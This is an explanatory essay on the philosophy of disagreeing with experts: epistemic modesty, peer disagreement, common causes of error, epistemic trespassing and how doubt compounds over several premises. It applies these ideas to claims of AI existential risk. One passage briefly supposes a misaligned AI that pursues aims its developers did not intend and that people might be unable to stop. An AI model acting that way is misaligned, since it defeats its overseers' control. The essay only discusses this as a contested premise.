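# Disagreeing with experts on one question or rejecting a field's whole picture, and where claims of AI existential risk fall

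## Narrow and sweeping disagreement with experts

Narrow dissent means rejecting expert opinion on one delimited question while accepting the rest of the field's picture. A patient who trusts modern medicine but thinks her doctors are wrong about one drug is a narrow dissenter. Sweeping dissent means rejecting many of a field's claims at once, or the methods and assumptions on which most of them rest. An example is a patient who thinks that most medical research is worthless and that the treatments built on it are too. Most people feel that the patient who rejects medicine has more to explain than the patient who rejects one drug. Philosophers study whether this is right, how much more she has to explain, and why, in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy about how people should form beliefs in light of what others believe. The answers bear on the claim that artificial intelligence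 threatens human survival, and on sweeping doubt about deep learning, the method behind current AI systems.

### Credence and deference

Philosophers who work on disagreement usually treat belief as a matter of degree. A person's credence in a claim is the probability they give it, from 0 to 1. Disagreements can therefore differ in size as well as direction. A person with a credence of 0.3 and an expert with a credence of 0.05 both think the claim is probably false, but they may act very differently. People defer, partly or completely, when they move their credence towards that of others they judge more reliable on the question.

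Gregory Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), argues for epistemic modesty, the view that one's credences should follow those of peers and experts, with little or no extra weight for one's own judgment. He starts with two equally good judges, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After they have shared everything they noticed, Adam's credence is still 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. A third person, Oliver, hasn't seen the tree and knows only the two credences and that the judges are equally good. He has no reason to lean either way, so he settles on 0.6. If Adam and Beatrice disagreed in the same way about ten thousand trees, Oliver would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by always siding with one of them. Lewis concludes that Adam and Beatrice should move to 0.6 as well, because they also know that they are equally good judges.

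The natural objection is that only Adam has seen the leaves. Lewis replies that Adam's 0.8 already takes the leaves into account. If Adam moves to 0.6 and then edges back up because the leaves look like oak leaves, he counts them twice.

The same applies even more strongly to experts, because a layperson is not their equal. Lewis gives the example of a student who learns in a first economics course a simple argument that a minimum wage must destroy jobs, then finds that a panel of 38 American economists split fairly evenly on whether it hurts low-skilled employment. The economists are much more likely to have weighed this argument against others the student hasn't met than to have forgotten it, so their credences probably already account for it. When two people differ in reliability, Lewis thinks they should settle on a credence closer to that of the more reliable person. He thinks a layperson's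 own view should count for almost nothing against the view of real specialists.

Lewis admits that simple averaging is only an approximation, and he repeats a counterexample from the software developer Hal Finney. Two coins are hidden. You see one, I see the other, and both show heads. Asked for the probability that both are heads, each of us says 1/2. Either of us would have said 0 after seeing tails, so our two answers together show that both coins are heads. The right answer is therefore 1, but averaging ignores this evidence and gives 1/2.

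*Epistemic modesty*, a post on the blog Thinking Complete from about the same time, raises a worse difficulty. If one peer's disagreement can move a person's credence from 0.8 to 0.5, the opinions of billions of others should overwhelm her own, and nobody could ever rationally defy a consensus. Lewis accepts something close to this. He thinks that most mavericks are wrong, including most of those who believe they have new evidence. He also sees that research would stop if everyone merely deferred, so he separates a person's credence "by my lights" from her credence all things considered. A scientist can then spend years on a theory that she would bet against. Lewis concedes that most philosophers who have studied the matter reject modesty as strong as his, so a modest person should apparently give modesty up. He responds by exempting modesty from its own rule, which he calls inelegant. These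 difficulties do not affect the weaker claim that a dissenter needs some reason to think herself the better judge on the question at hand, and that claim is enough to raise the problem of breadth.

Deference also requires a consensus to defer to, which can be hard to find. At a conference discussion, Lewis and Habryka (2018) considered whether God exists. Most theologians and most people worldwide think so, while most philosophers don't. Most philosophers of religion, who spend the most time on the arguments, do, though perhaps because believers tend to choose that specialty. Lewis acknowledged the danger of picking whichever group gives the answer one wants. His essay gives an example that leaves less room for this. Anyone who asked in the early 1940s whether a vastly more powerful explosive was coming would probably have heard "no" from explosives experts and "yes" from the physicists of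 the Manhattan Project. Agreeing with the physicists would then have meant dissenting from the mainstream view among explosives experts.

### Yudkowsky and the Bank of Japan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong and was an early advocate of the view that AI could cause human extinction, argued against epistemic modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He thinks how far to trust an institution depends on its incentives. A $20 bill that has lain on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours is almost certainly fake or glued down, because otherwise someone would have taken it. Similarly, anyone who spots an error in the price of a large company's stock can make a fortune by trading on it, and the trade corrects the error. An amateur who thinks such a stock is a bargain should therefore doubt his own judgment first.

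Yudkowsky thought the Bank of Japan was in a very different position. He believed that it was creating too little money and that this was costing Japan trillions of dollars in lost growth. Only the bank could change the money supply, and its governors earned no bonus if the economy did well. Outsiders who saw the mistake couldn't profit from it, because Japanese share prices already reflected the bad policy. He concluded that such an error could last for years even if outsiders noticed it, so moderate evidence was enough to believe the bank was making one.

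Yudkowsky learned of the error from economists who blog, including Scott Sumner. He had seen them make correct predictions and had followed their reasoning as best he could. The case is a good model of narrow dissent because he accepted mainstream macroeconomics, which his complaint relied on, and rejected only one institution's judgment on one policy. Ben Bernanke had also written papers on what the bank was doing wrong, Nobel laureates had criticised it, and Japanese governments had pressed it to change course. In the comments under the first chapter, one reader objected that a modest person could have reached the same verdict by trusting economists with a good record over a bank with poor incentives. That seems right, and it weakens the case as an argument against modesty. Lewis also quotes Sumner as holding that an economist with dictatorial power should carry out the consensus policy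 rather than his own, so Yudkowsky was more confident in Sumner's judgment than Sumner thought anyone should be.

In 2013 the Bank of Japan's new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, began to create money on a huge scale. Yudkowsky reports that real (inflation-adjusted) output had been trending downward and then grew by 2.3%, and he treats this as confirmation of his view. Matthew Barnett checked the claim against official figures in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023). On his reading, real output had not been falling before 2013, except during the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and he could see no clear change of trend afterwards. The bank also did not achieve lasting inflation near its 2% target until 2022; Barnett attributes a brief jump in prices in April 2014 to a rise in sales tax.

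A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that Japan's working-age population was shrinking, so steady growth may itself have been an achievement, and that inflation stayed so low that the bank arguably never did enough to test the theory. Barnett himself doesn't say that creating more money was a mistake. Yudkowsky may well have sided with the right economists, but on Barnett's figures, the evidence he gave that he had been right, and that the error was worth trillions, does not hold up.

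The economist Robin Hanson had pointed out a more general gap in the book's argument when it came out. In *Why Be Contrarian?* (2017), he agrees that bad incentives spoil a good deal of official advice, and that people can often do better by acting for themselves, for instance by buying index funds when advisers recommend active investment. But it doesn't follow that a reader can tell which side is right when experts disagree with each other. The reader would have to be better than those experts at judging whose judgment to trust. Yudkowsky suggests signs of this ability, such as knowing probability theory or practising against biases, but Hanson finds no evidence in the book that they are reliable. In effect, Hanson recommends narrow dissent, since he accepts that someone trying to make a big advance should think immodestly within that topic, and suspects that it might be even better to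 limit the habit to that topic.

His worry matters more the wider the dissent, because incentives are bad in many places. Yudkowsky wants readers to judge the competence of each part of society separately, but a less careful reader could take the same argument as a reason to disbelieve central banks, doctors and universities all at once.

### Three measures of breadth

A person's disagreement with experts can be broad in at least three senses. She may reject many claims, reject something that much else in the field depends on, or hold a view that conflicts with several fields. People often treat these as the same, but a disagreement can be broad in one sense without being broad in the others.

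Suppose a surveyor reports forty findings about an old house, and twenty-five of them are damp readings from one moisture meter. Ana, who wants to buy the house, disputes eight small findings about gutters, carpets and paint, none of which affects anything else in the report. Ben disputes only that the meter works, but if he is right, twenty-five findings lose their support. Carla disputes only that the lime tree by the back wall will crack the foundations. No other finding depends on this one, but a tree specialist, a structural engineer and a geologist have each reached the same conclusion as the surveyor. Ana's disagreement is the most sweeping if we count the claims disputed, Ben's if we count the findings that depend on them, and Carla's if we count the fields contradicted.

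Ben hasn't said that the walls are dry. If the meter is broken, its readings give him no reason to think they are damp, and he is left with whatever he would have guessed about an old house without any readings. He would need other evidence to say that all twenty-five places are dry. Similarly, someone who rejects a field's methods may suspend judgment on its conclusions or assert the opposite, and asserting the opposite takes much more support.

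Yudkowsky's disagreement with the Bank of Japan was narrow on every measure, because it concerned one policy in a single field, and little else in economics depended on it.

### Is breadth costly or cheap?

Two intuitions conflict. According to one, every departure from expert opinion needs its own justification, so broad disagreement is harder to defend. Someone who disputes eight findings has eight chances to be wrong. Ana has to be right about the gutters, the carpets and the paint, and a good reason to doubt the surveyor on gutters doesn't support her view of the carpets.

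A related popular saying is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous in 1979. Deming (2016) traces it to eighteenth-century criticism of miracles and argues that, because Sagan never defined "extraordinary", people have been able to use the saying against research on anomalies and even against well-supported mainstream hypotheses. Without a definition, we can't use it to decide whether rejecting many ordinary claims amounts to making one extraordinary claim.

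The opposing intuition is that a sweeping disagreement may need little more argument than a narrow one, because one flaw can explain many errors. Ben needs only one argument about one meter. Lewis's case for modesty relies on an assumption that leaves room for this. He points out that when many people guess the number of sweets in a jar, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of guessers, so the average of a hundred guesses is about ten times closer than a single guess. That works if the errors are independent and scatter around the true number. If thick glass makes the jar look fuller to everybody, all hundred people guess too high, and averaging does not remove the error. The glass is a common cause of error, meaning one flaw that makes many judgments wrong together. Someone who has noticed it has a reason to doubt all hundred guesses.

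Lewis would ask such a person, "How are you better?" Whatever political bias distorts the work of professional economists probably distorts that of amateur economists too, and the professionals still know more. Even experts with a bias that the outsider lacks may be more reliable than the outsider overall. He is most suspicious of debunking arguments so general that they leave the dissenter with no peers whose disagreement could count against her. So someone who rejects a field's whole picture on the strength of a single argument has to show that the flaw affects all the judgments in question, and that she is free of it or can correct for it.

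The AI existential risk claim is that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future or of most of its prospects. The version that has caused most of the argument concerns misaligned AI, a system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The claim can look like narrow dissent from whichever experts think such a catastrophe unlikely, because it can be read as one forecast about one technology. But it rests on separate premises about how capable AI will become, what aims its training will produce, and whether people could stop it. These premises involve computer science, economics and politics, so a critic may see the claim as sweeping dissent. People also disagree about whether the premises contradict anything those fields have established or only go beyond it.

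## Philosophical arguments about how breadth changes the force of a disagreement

Lewis's case for modesty starts with two judges who disagree about one tree. Someone who rejects a field's whole picture disagrees with its experts about hundreds of connected questions, and several philosophers think this changes how much the experts' opinion should move her. Oddly, their arguments imply that the more widely she disagrees with the experts, the less their opinion seems to count against her.

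### Ann and Beth

Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, agrees with Lewis about simple cases. Suppose two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch the same race, and one is confident that Horse A won while the other is confident that Horse B did. Elga thinks both should now regard the two answers as equally likely to be right. If each could reasonably stay 70% confident in her own answer, then after many such disagreements each would be almost certain that she had the better record, without ever hearing the official results. Elga thinks it is absurd that she could find out she was the better judge merely by disagreeing with someone.

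The argument applies only between epistemic peers. In Elga's sense, you count someone as your peer on a question if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be wrong if you disagreed about it. You make this estimate without relying on your own reasoning about the question. A person can be clever, careful and well informed without being your peer in this sense.

In Elga's example, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights have a prominent place in ethics. Ann thinks Beth got most of these questions wrong. So even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about that too. She doesn't count Beth as a peer on abortion and has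 no reason to split the difference. Elga adds that if a friend has been wrong often enough on related questions, her disagreement should make you more confident.

Ann seems to be arguing in a circle, because she takes for granted that she is right about souls and rights. Perhaps she should treat the whole cluster as one question and ask how likely Beth is to be right about it. Elga replies that this question has no definite answer. If you know Jennifer Lopez partly from the tabloids, you can say what you would think of her without them, but not what you would think of her if you set aside your belief that the Earth exists, because too many of your other beliefs depend on it. Ann is in a similar position once she has set aside most of her ethics and politics. She may still think that Beth is good at mathematics, but she has also had to set aside her views on how far that carries over to moral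 questions.

Elga limits the conclusion to very deep disagreements. If Ann and Beth shared most of their political outlook and differed only over abortion and a few closely linked issues, Ann would have to give Beth's view significant weight.

The same reasoning seems to apply to experts. A patient who doubts one drug trusts her doctors about everything else, so by her own standards they are good judges of drugs and their disagreement should worry her. A patient who rejects all of medicine thinks doctors are wrong about nearly every related question, so she has no reason to count them as peers, let alone as better judges. It looks as though the first patient would no longer need to worry about her doctors' disagreement if she came to doubt everything else they believe.

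This escape doesn't work if she comes to reject medicine gradually. While she still trusts her doctors about other treatments, their verdict on the drug should affect her view of it, and so should their verdict on the next treatment she begins to doubt. To end up rejecting medicine, she has to discount, at every step, people she had good reason to trust at the time. Elga does allow for a sudden change of outlook, and thinks that someone who has gone through a religious conversion or a scientific revolution should heavily discount her earlier opinions. But if a single argument turns her against medicine, she met it while she still trusted doctors, so their opinion of it should have affected whether she accepted it.

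### Judging the other side without assuming you are right

Much of this relies on a principle that David Christensen calls Independence in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011). Under this principle, when you judge how reliable someone is about a disputed claim, you may not rely on the reasoning that led to your own view of it. Suppose two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The first can't cite her own calculation as evidence that her friend made a mistake. If she could, a layperson could dismiss any number of experts on the grounds that they deny something true.

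Some philosophers reject the requirement. On what Elga calls the right-reasons view, a person who has weighed the evidence correctly may keep her belief even though a peer disagrees. Breadth itself then doesn't matter, since a dissenter who has weighed the evidence correctly on forty claims can stand by all forty. But people who got it wrong also think they weighed the evidence correctly, so the view is little help to someone trying to find out whether she did. People who accept some version of Independence also disagree about its wording. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to Christensen's formulation and defends a revised one.

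Christensen also discusses a case adapted from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. A graduate student in meteorology learns that a stranger in his seminar disagrees with him about one claim, and he becomes less confident of it. Then he finds that they disagree about two dozen more, most of them unrelated to each other. It would be strange for him to lose confidence in all these claims, and he should start to doubt the stranger instead. Kelly uses this case against Elga's argument about the horse races, because the student seems to learn that he is the better judge just by counting disagreements.

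Christensen answers with a model. In it, 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, and the other 1%, published by Acme, are right only 1% of the time. You have excellent reason to think yours is not an Acme. A stranger's almanac then contradicts yours on one entry. If the entries are yes-or-no claims and the errors are independent, your confidence in that entry should fall from 98% to about 60%. If the almanacs also disagree on a second entry, your confidence in the first should return to about 93%, and after a third disagreement it should be above 99%. By the seventeenth, the number Christensen uses, the stranger almost certainly has an Acme, and because an Acme is nearly always wrong, your confidence ends up higher than it started.

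It makes no difference whether the stranger states his claims one at a time or joins them in a single sentence. Someone who is fairly confident of each of many independent claims should be extremely confident that they aren't all false, so she can immediately dismiss a denial of all of them. This reasoning depends on the claims being independent. If all seventeen entries came from one table, the disagreement would be a single difference and would show much less about either almanac as a whole. Similarly, Ben's rejection of twenty-five damp readings in the earlier house survey example is weaker evidence of bad judgment than it looks, because all the readings came from one meter.

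The model of Christensen's student, who faces one stranger, can be extended to someone who rejects a field and so faces many experts. Suppose there is one chance in ten thousand that your own almanac is an Acme after all, and that ten strangers' almanacs agree with each other and contradict yours on all seventeen entries. If the ten came from the general supply independently, the chance that all of them are Acmes is one in a hundred billion billion, so it is far more likely that yours is the Acme. But if all ten are copies of one book, that chance is one in a hundred, and the odds are about a hundred to one in favor of yours.

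So sweeping dissent can be reasonable if the experts' judgments share a cause of error, but it is very hard to justify if the experts reached them independently. Most fields fall in between. Researchers learn from the same textbooks and review each other's work, but they also compete and run separate experiments. In the model, you also had strong reason to trust your own almanac because you knew who published it, and a real dissenter may have no comparable reason to trust their own view.

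### What is left to judge by

Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who disagrees with you and adds that nearly everyone is deluded. The man disputes so many of your beliefs that Independence leaves you with almost nothing to use against him. A strict rule would have you move towards his view unless you have independent reason to think yourself the better judge. Christensen rejects this rule because it would make you give up nearly everything as soon as you met someone who denied it all. He prefers a rule that has you move only to the extent that you have independent reason to think the other person at least as good a judge as you.

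Katia Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, defends the milder rule. She argues that as a disagreement deepens, you have fewer grounds for thinking the other person is your peer, and so less reason to compromise. A friend who shares your morals and differs only about abortion should trouble you most. A political opponent who differs about many moral questions should trouble you less, and Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath who rejects all your moral views, should hardly trouble you at all. The most extreme case is Zelda, who disagrees with you about everything.

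This account is more gradual than Elga's. Christensen doubts that Ann has no opinion of Beth's judgment once the cluster of issues is set aside, since she still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He also points out that the pressure seems to weaken gradually as a dispute widens, which is hard to explain if Ann has a definite opinion of Beth up to some point and none beyond it. Vavova agrees with the philosopher Hilary Kornblith that Ann and Beth still have enough in common to be worried by each other's views.

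Vavova argues that when you and Zelda have no common ground, you have no independent reason to think she is as reliable as you are, or that she is less reliable. So her disagreement alone doesn't require you to change your mind, and it doesn't entitle you to look down on her. What you should believe depends on the rest of your evidence. Vavova thinks disagreement matters when it suggests that you have made a mistake by your own standards, and Zelda's can't do that because her standards are so different. The same reasoning applies to the people a sweeping dissenter disagrees with, so they needn't treat her as a peer.

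Nathan King, another philosopher, thinks this is too lenient. He argues that if you can't tell whether you are in a better position than someone who disagrees with you, your belief is at least partly undermined. Vavova replies that a standard this strong leads to doubt about everything and has little to do with disagreement in particular. That reply is good when the other person is Zelda, but less useful to someone who rejects a scientific field. She and the scientists still agree on arithmetic, ordinary observation and most of the rest of science, so she has plenty of independent evidence about how reliable they are.

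Rejecting astronomy and rejecting astrology are about equally broad disagreements, since each means disagreeing with practitioners about almost everything they specialise in. But anyone can check that eclipses arrive when astronomers predict them, without accepting any theory of how the planets move, and astrologers have no comparable record. Someone who rejects a whole field should therefore ask how it has done on tests that outsiders can check. If it has passed many of them, the breadth of her disagreement is no excuse for ignoring its experts. If such tests hardly exist, as in theology or much of philosophy, she has less reason to defer, and also less reason to trust her own opinion.

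### How a narrow dissent can spread

A dissenter may reject more than she realises. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a physicist never tests a hypothesis in isolation. To derive a prediction, she also needs other assumptions, for instance about how her instruments work. If the prediction fails, she learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the idea from physics to all our beliefs about the world, and held that we can keep any belief if we are willing to change enough others. The Duhem–Quine thesis is the general claim that a test bears on a group of assumptions, never on one alone.

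Suppose geologists date a lava flow at two million years by measuring how much argon has built up in it from the radioactive decay of potassium. A critic accepts the rest of geology but thinks the flow is only ten thousand years old. The geologists' date assumes that the lava lost its argon while molten, that no argon has entered or left the rock since, that potassium decays at a constant rate, and that the laboratory measured correctly. The critic has to reject at least one of these assumptions.

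If she thinks this lava kept some old argon when it erupted, her disagreement is only about this rock. Lava sometimes does keep old argon, and other methods can test whether it happened here. If she instead thinks potassium used to decay faster, it would have had to decay about two hundred times faster on average for the past ten thousand years. Every other date geologists have obtained by this method would be wrong, and physicists would have to explain what had changed, so she would be disagreeing with both fields.

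The dissenter may not know which assumption failed, and she can divide her doubt among several. But if her credence that the flow is young is 0.9, her credences that the four assumptions are false must total at least 0.9. She can't be 95% confident of each assumption, because her doubts would then total only 0.2. We can fairly test how broad a disagreement is by asking the dissenter how confident she is of each connected belief and checking whether her answers are consistent.

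The thesis also limits what her critics can claim. A defender of the orthodox date may accuse her of rejecting nuclear physics when she only suspects some leftover argon. The evidence doesn't force her to give up the most important assumption in the group, so her critics can't insist that she has. But she can't indefinitely blame leftover argon for one rock and a faulty laboratory for the next while insisting that the dating method is sound in general.

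### Questions that several fields share

The lava flow involved both geology and physics, but other questions depend on so many fields that it is hard to say whose opinion a dissenter is rejecting. Nathan Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls these hybridized questions. His example is what caused the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. The question of whether people have free will has also become hybridized. Philosophers once treated it mainly as a matter of analysing concepts, but neuroscientists and psychologists have since produced relevant evidence.

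Ballantyne calls an expert in one field an epistemic trespasser when he passes judgment in another field where he lacks competence. Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers ran trials and found no such effect, and Pauling accused them of fraud. Trespassing is much harder to notice on a hybrid question, which spans several fields, because a specialist can answer it without feeling that he has left his own. Ballantyne thinks an expert who realises he lacks another field's evidence or skills should become less confident, unless he has a good defence.

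Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might give and thinks that each will usually fail. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne dismisses astrology on these grounds, but he warns that calling a field worthless is easier than knowing that it is. The second is that evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the matter, though he should then wonder why the debate continues. The third is that his skills carry over to the other field.

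Skills do sometimes carry over. In an experiment from 1908, repeated in 1941, boys shot at a target under water. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. But the same principle applied at both depths. Ballantyne cites other psychological research to argue that skills often fail to transfer between fields, and that people often don't notice when this happens. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. They add that trespassers must have a good sense of how to defer, and to whom.

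*Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, criticises Ballantyne and points out that it also matters who decides where a field's boundaries run. A profession doesn't become expert on a question just because people usually ask its members, as in Lewis's example of the explosives experts and the physicists.

Under Ballantyne's definitions, a hybrid question may have no experts. An expert on a question needs enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to weigh it. If the evidence comes from four fields, the world's leading authority in one may be a novice in the other three. A few people do learn enough, and Ballantyne praises the philosopher Alfred Mele, who learned enough of the science to judge the claim that science has shown free will to be an illusion. But Ballantyne thinks most of the scientists and philosophers who work on free will have not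 done the same.

A specialist can avoid trespassing by answering only part of the question. A climatologist can say how cold the Earth would have become if an asteroid had thrown up a certain amount of dust, and leave others to work out how much dust there was. Ballantyne counts conditional claims like this as within a specialist's field. Someone still has to combine the parts, and even the best climatologist is not necessarily good at that.

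So a specialist in one part of a hybrid question has some authority over the whole, but more to refute a claim than to establish one. A geologist who showed that the asteroid struck a million years after the dinosaurs died out would refute the claim that it killed them, whatever the other specialists thought. Showing that the dates matched would not establish the claim, because it also depends on what the impact did to the climate and which animals could survive it. Whether AI threatens human survival is also a hybrid question. A computer scientist who refutes a premise that the argument needs has refuted the argument, but one who simply thinks the conclusion unlikely may be relying on views about economics or politics, where he has no special competence.

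A person can therefore reject what most specialists in a field believe about a hybrid question without rejecting anything they know as specialists. Her disagreement with them may be narrow even though the question is enormous. But she doesn't gain authority over the whole question just because they lack it. She too needs evidence and skills from several fields, and if she is an outsider to all of them, she is in a worse position than the specialists, who each know at least one.

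## How doubt adds up over several contested premises

Anyone who answers a hybrid question has to combine judgments about several premises, and small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The size of that doubt depends on whether the doubts about the premises are connected, so two people can agree about every premise taken alone and still disagree widely about the conclusion.

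### The chain rule

Suppose Dora, a retired teacher, thinks that a disused railway line would cover its costs if it reopened. She is right only if the old viaduct is sound, the landowners sell, the builders keep to their budget, enough passengers come, and the government keeps paying a subsidy. This makes hers a composite claim, one that holds only if several separate premises are all true.

The chain rule of probability gives the chance that they all hold. It is the product of each premise's probability given the premises before it:

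P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The same calculation applies to longer lists. If Dora gives 0.9 to the viaduct being sound, 0.9 to the landowners selling if it is, and 0.9 to each of the other three premises if the earlier ones hold, her credence in the whole claim should be 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. She is confident of every premise, but she should think it only somewhat more likely than not that the line would pay.

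Each number after the first is a conditional probability, the probability of one claim assuming another is true. Leaving out the assumption can cause large errors. Suppose the viaduct has a 0.5 chance of being sound, and the builders have a 0.8 chance of keeping to budget if it is sound and no chance if it isn't. The chance that both premises hold is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. Someone who forgot the assumption would multiply the builders' overall chance of keeping to budget, 0.4, by 0.5 and get 0.2, counting the risk of an unsound viaduct twice.

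### Two ways to defer

Suppose railway planners give each premise a probability of only 0.5, assuming the earlier premises are true. Their credence in Dora's claim should then be 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. How far should Dora move her own credence towards theirs?

The simplest answer is to take an average, as Lewis had the two judges of the oak tree do, giving more weight to anyone more reliable. Kuan (2020) examines this rule in *Beyond linear conciliation*, using the example of two historians who disagree about whether a Polish barber was Jack the Ripper.

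Dora generously counts herself as the planners' equal, so she averages her credences with theirs. If she defers premise by premise, her credence in each of the five premises becomes 0.7, and multiplying these gives a credence in the claim of 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. If she defers on the conclusion instead, she averages the two credences in the claim itself, 0.59 and 0.03, and gets about 0.31. The second answer is nearly twice the first, although she gives the planners the same weight both times.

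Averaging two people's credences is like tossing a coin to decide whose number to use. In premise-by-premise deference, Dora tosses a new coin for each premise, so she has one chance in 32 of using her own numbers throughout. In deference on the conclusion, she tosses one coin for the whole argument and has one chance in two. The gap therefore reflects an assumption about whether the better judge of one premise is also the better judge of the others. Under premise-by-premise deference, if Dora turns out to be the better judge of viaducts, that has no bearing on whether she is the better judge of passenger numbers. Deference on the conclusion assumes that either she or the planners are the better judge of everything.

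We can see this by supposing that Dora defers on the conclusion and the premises then come true one at a time. She starts with a credence of 0.70 that the viaduct is sound. If it is, she has some evidence that she is a better judge than the planners, because she expected it more strongly, so she should lean towards her own view of the landowners and give that premise 0.76. Her credences in the remaining three premises, each given those before it, would be 0.81, 0.84 and 0.87. Multiplying all five gives a credence of 0.31 that every premise is true.

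Kuan regards this sort of shift as a defect in simple averaging. In one version of the Ripper case, the historians reach 0.67 if they average their credences and then learn a new fact, but 0.60 if each takes the fact into account first. Kuan argues that the order is irrelevant to who committed the murders, so it shouldn't affect the answer. A related complaint is that averaging can make two premises look connected when everyone thinks they aren't. Wagner (2009), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, finds severe limits on any attempt to avoid this while giving peers equal weight.

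In Dora's case, though, the connection seems reasonable. Even if she and the planners agree that the state of the viaduct has nothing to do with the landowners, they can still learn from it which of them tends to be right about railways.

Kuan prefers other kinds of average, including geometric ones. Dora's 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and the planners' 0.5 to odds of 1 to 1. The geometric mean of these odds is 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. If Dora averages this way on each premise and still treats the premises as independent, she gets 0.75⁵, or about 0.24, for the conclusion. If she averages only on the conclusion, she gets about 0.18. The two results still differ, but deferring on the conclusion now gives the lower one.

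Deferring premise by premise is easiest to defend when Dora has separate reasons to trust separate people, such as an engineer on the viaduct and a solicitor on the land. Finding out that the engineer is right would give her very little evidence about whether the solicitor is. This approach is harder to defend when she disagrees with one group of planners about everything because she is an optimist, or because the planners have all seen similar projects fail. A single difference then explains all five disagreements, and deferring on the conclusion is closer to the truth.

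The planners may also know more about the conclusion than about the premises. If they have watched thirty lines reopen, they may have a good idea of how many paid for themselves, even if they can't say which premise usually fails. But if they have never considered the question as a whole, their answer to it may be little more than a hunch, and Dora would do better to ask them about each premise.

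If Dora gives the planners more weight, as Lewis would want, both answers fall but still differ. With 90% of the weight on the planners, she gets about 0.05 by going through the premises and 0.09 by going straight to the conclusion.

### When several judgments share a cause

Dora's premises may be connected more directly. Perhaps all her optimism comes from one consultant's report. The report would then be a common cause of error, and she would be right about everything or wrong about everything depending on whether the consultant was careful or made the numbers up.

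A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose each of n premises, taken alone, has probability c. Let r be the chance that the judgments stand or fall together, and suppose that otherwise they are independent. The probability that all the premises hold is then:

P = r·c + (1 − r)·cⁿ

With c at 0.7, it gives these results:

| Number of premises | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
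| 2 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.70 |

If the judgments are independent, going from five premises to ten cuts the conclusion's probability to about a sixth. At r = 0.5 the same change makes little difference, and the probability stays above 0.35 however many premises we add. At r = 1 Dora's premises amount to a single premise, so adding more doesn't change the probability.

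Real judgments are usually messier, because some premises are closely connected and others hardly at all. The formula also doesn't show how to find r. But people who multiply the probabilities they would give each premise on its own are setting r at zero, often without noticing.

The same reasoning applies to someone who says a whole field is wrong. Suppose she rejects four of its conclusions, and each has a 5% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, the chance that she is right about all four is 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. If the errors all have the same cause, the chance can be as high as 5%.

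The sweeping claim can be as probable as a narrow one or 8,000 times less probable, depending on how the errors are related. It can never be more probable, because anyone who is right about all four points is right about each of them. If r, the chance of a shared cause, is only 0.1, the chance that all four conclusions are false is about 0.5%, some 800 times higher than if the errors were independent. A dissenter in this position would usually do better to look for evidence of a common cause than to refine four separate arguments.

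The chance that all four conclusions are false reaches the full 5% only if the cause would make the field wrong on every one of them. Many flaws only make a field unreliable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the method behind the four conclusions is worthless. If it is, each conclusion is as likely to be true as false, and if it isn't, they are all true. Each conclusion again has a 5% chance of being false, but the chance that all four are false is 10% × 0.5⁴, or about 0.6%.

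This is Ben's situation with the damp meter. He has a 10% chance of being right if he says only that the meter is worthless, but a 5% chance if he says that one particular wall is dry. So a sweeping doubt about a field's method can be more likely to be right than a narrow claim that the experts have one answer wrong. A doubter who also claims that all the field's answers are false is much less likely to be right.

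### When experts reject different premises

Deference is harder when the experts agree on the conclusion but not on the reasons. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe employees who own their company and have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. Three of them vote as follows:

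| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employee | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Second employee | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third employee | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each premise passes by two votes to one, but nobody accepts the conclusion that follows from them. Each employee is consistent, and the group becomes inconsistent only when it decides every question by majority vote, a problem called the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit prove that any procedure that meets a few undemanding conditions, not just majority voting, will sometimes run into it.

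Their theorem concerns yes-or-no judgments, but something similar happens with credences. Three experts might each give 0.9 to two premises and 0.1 to a third, with each doubting a different one. If the premises are independent, every expert's credence in the conclusion is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.08. But the average credence in each premise is about 0.63, and multiplying the three averages gives about 0.25. Taking simple averages premise by premise gives the higher answer here because the experts doubt different premises. It gave the lower answer in Dora's case because the planners doubted every premise more than she did.

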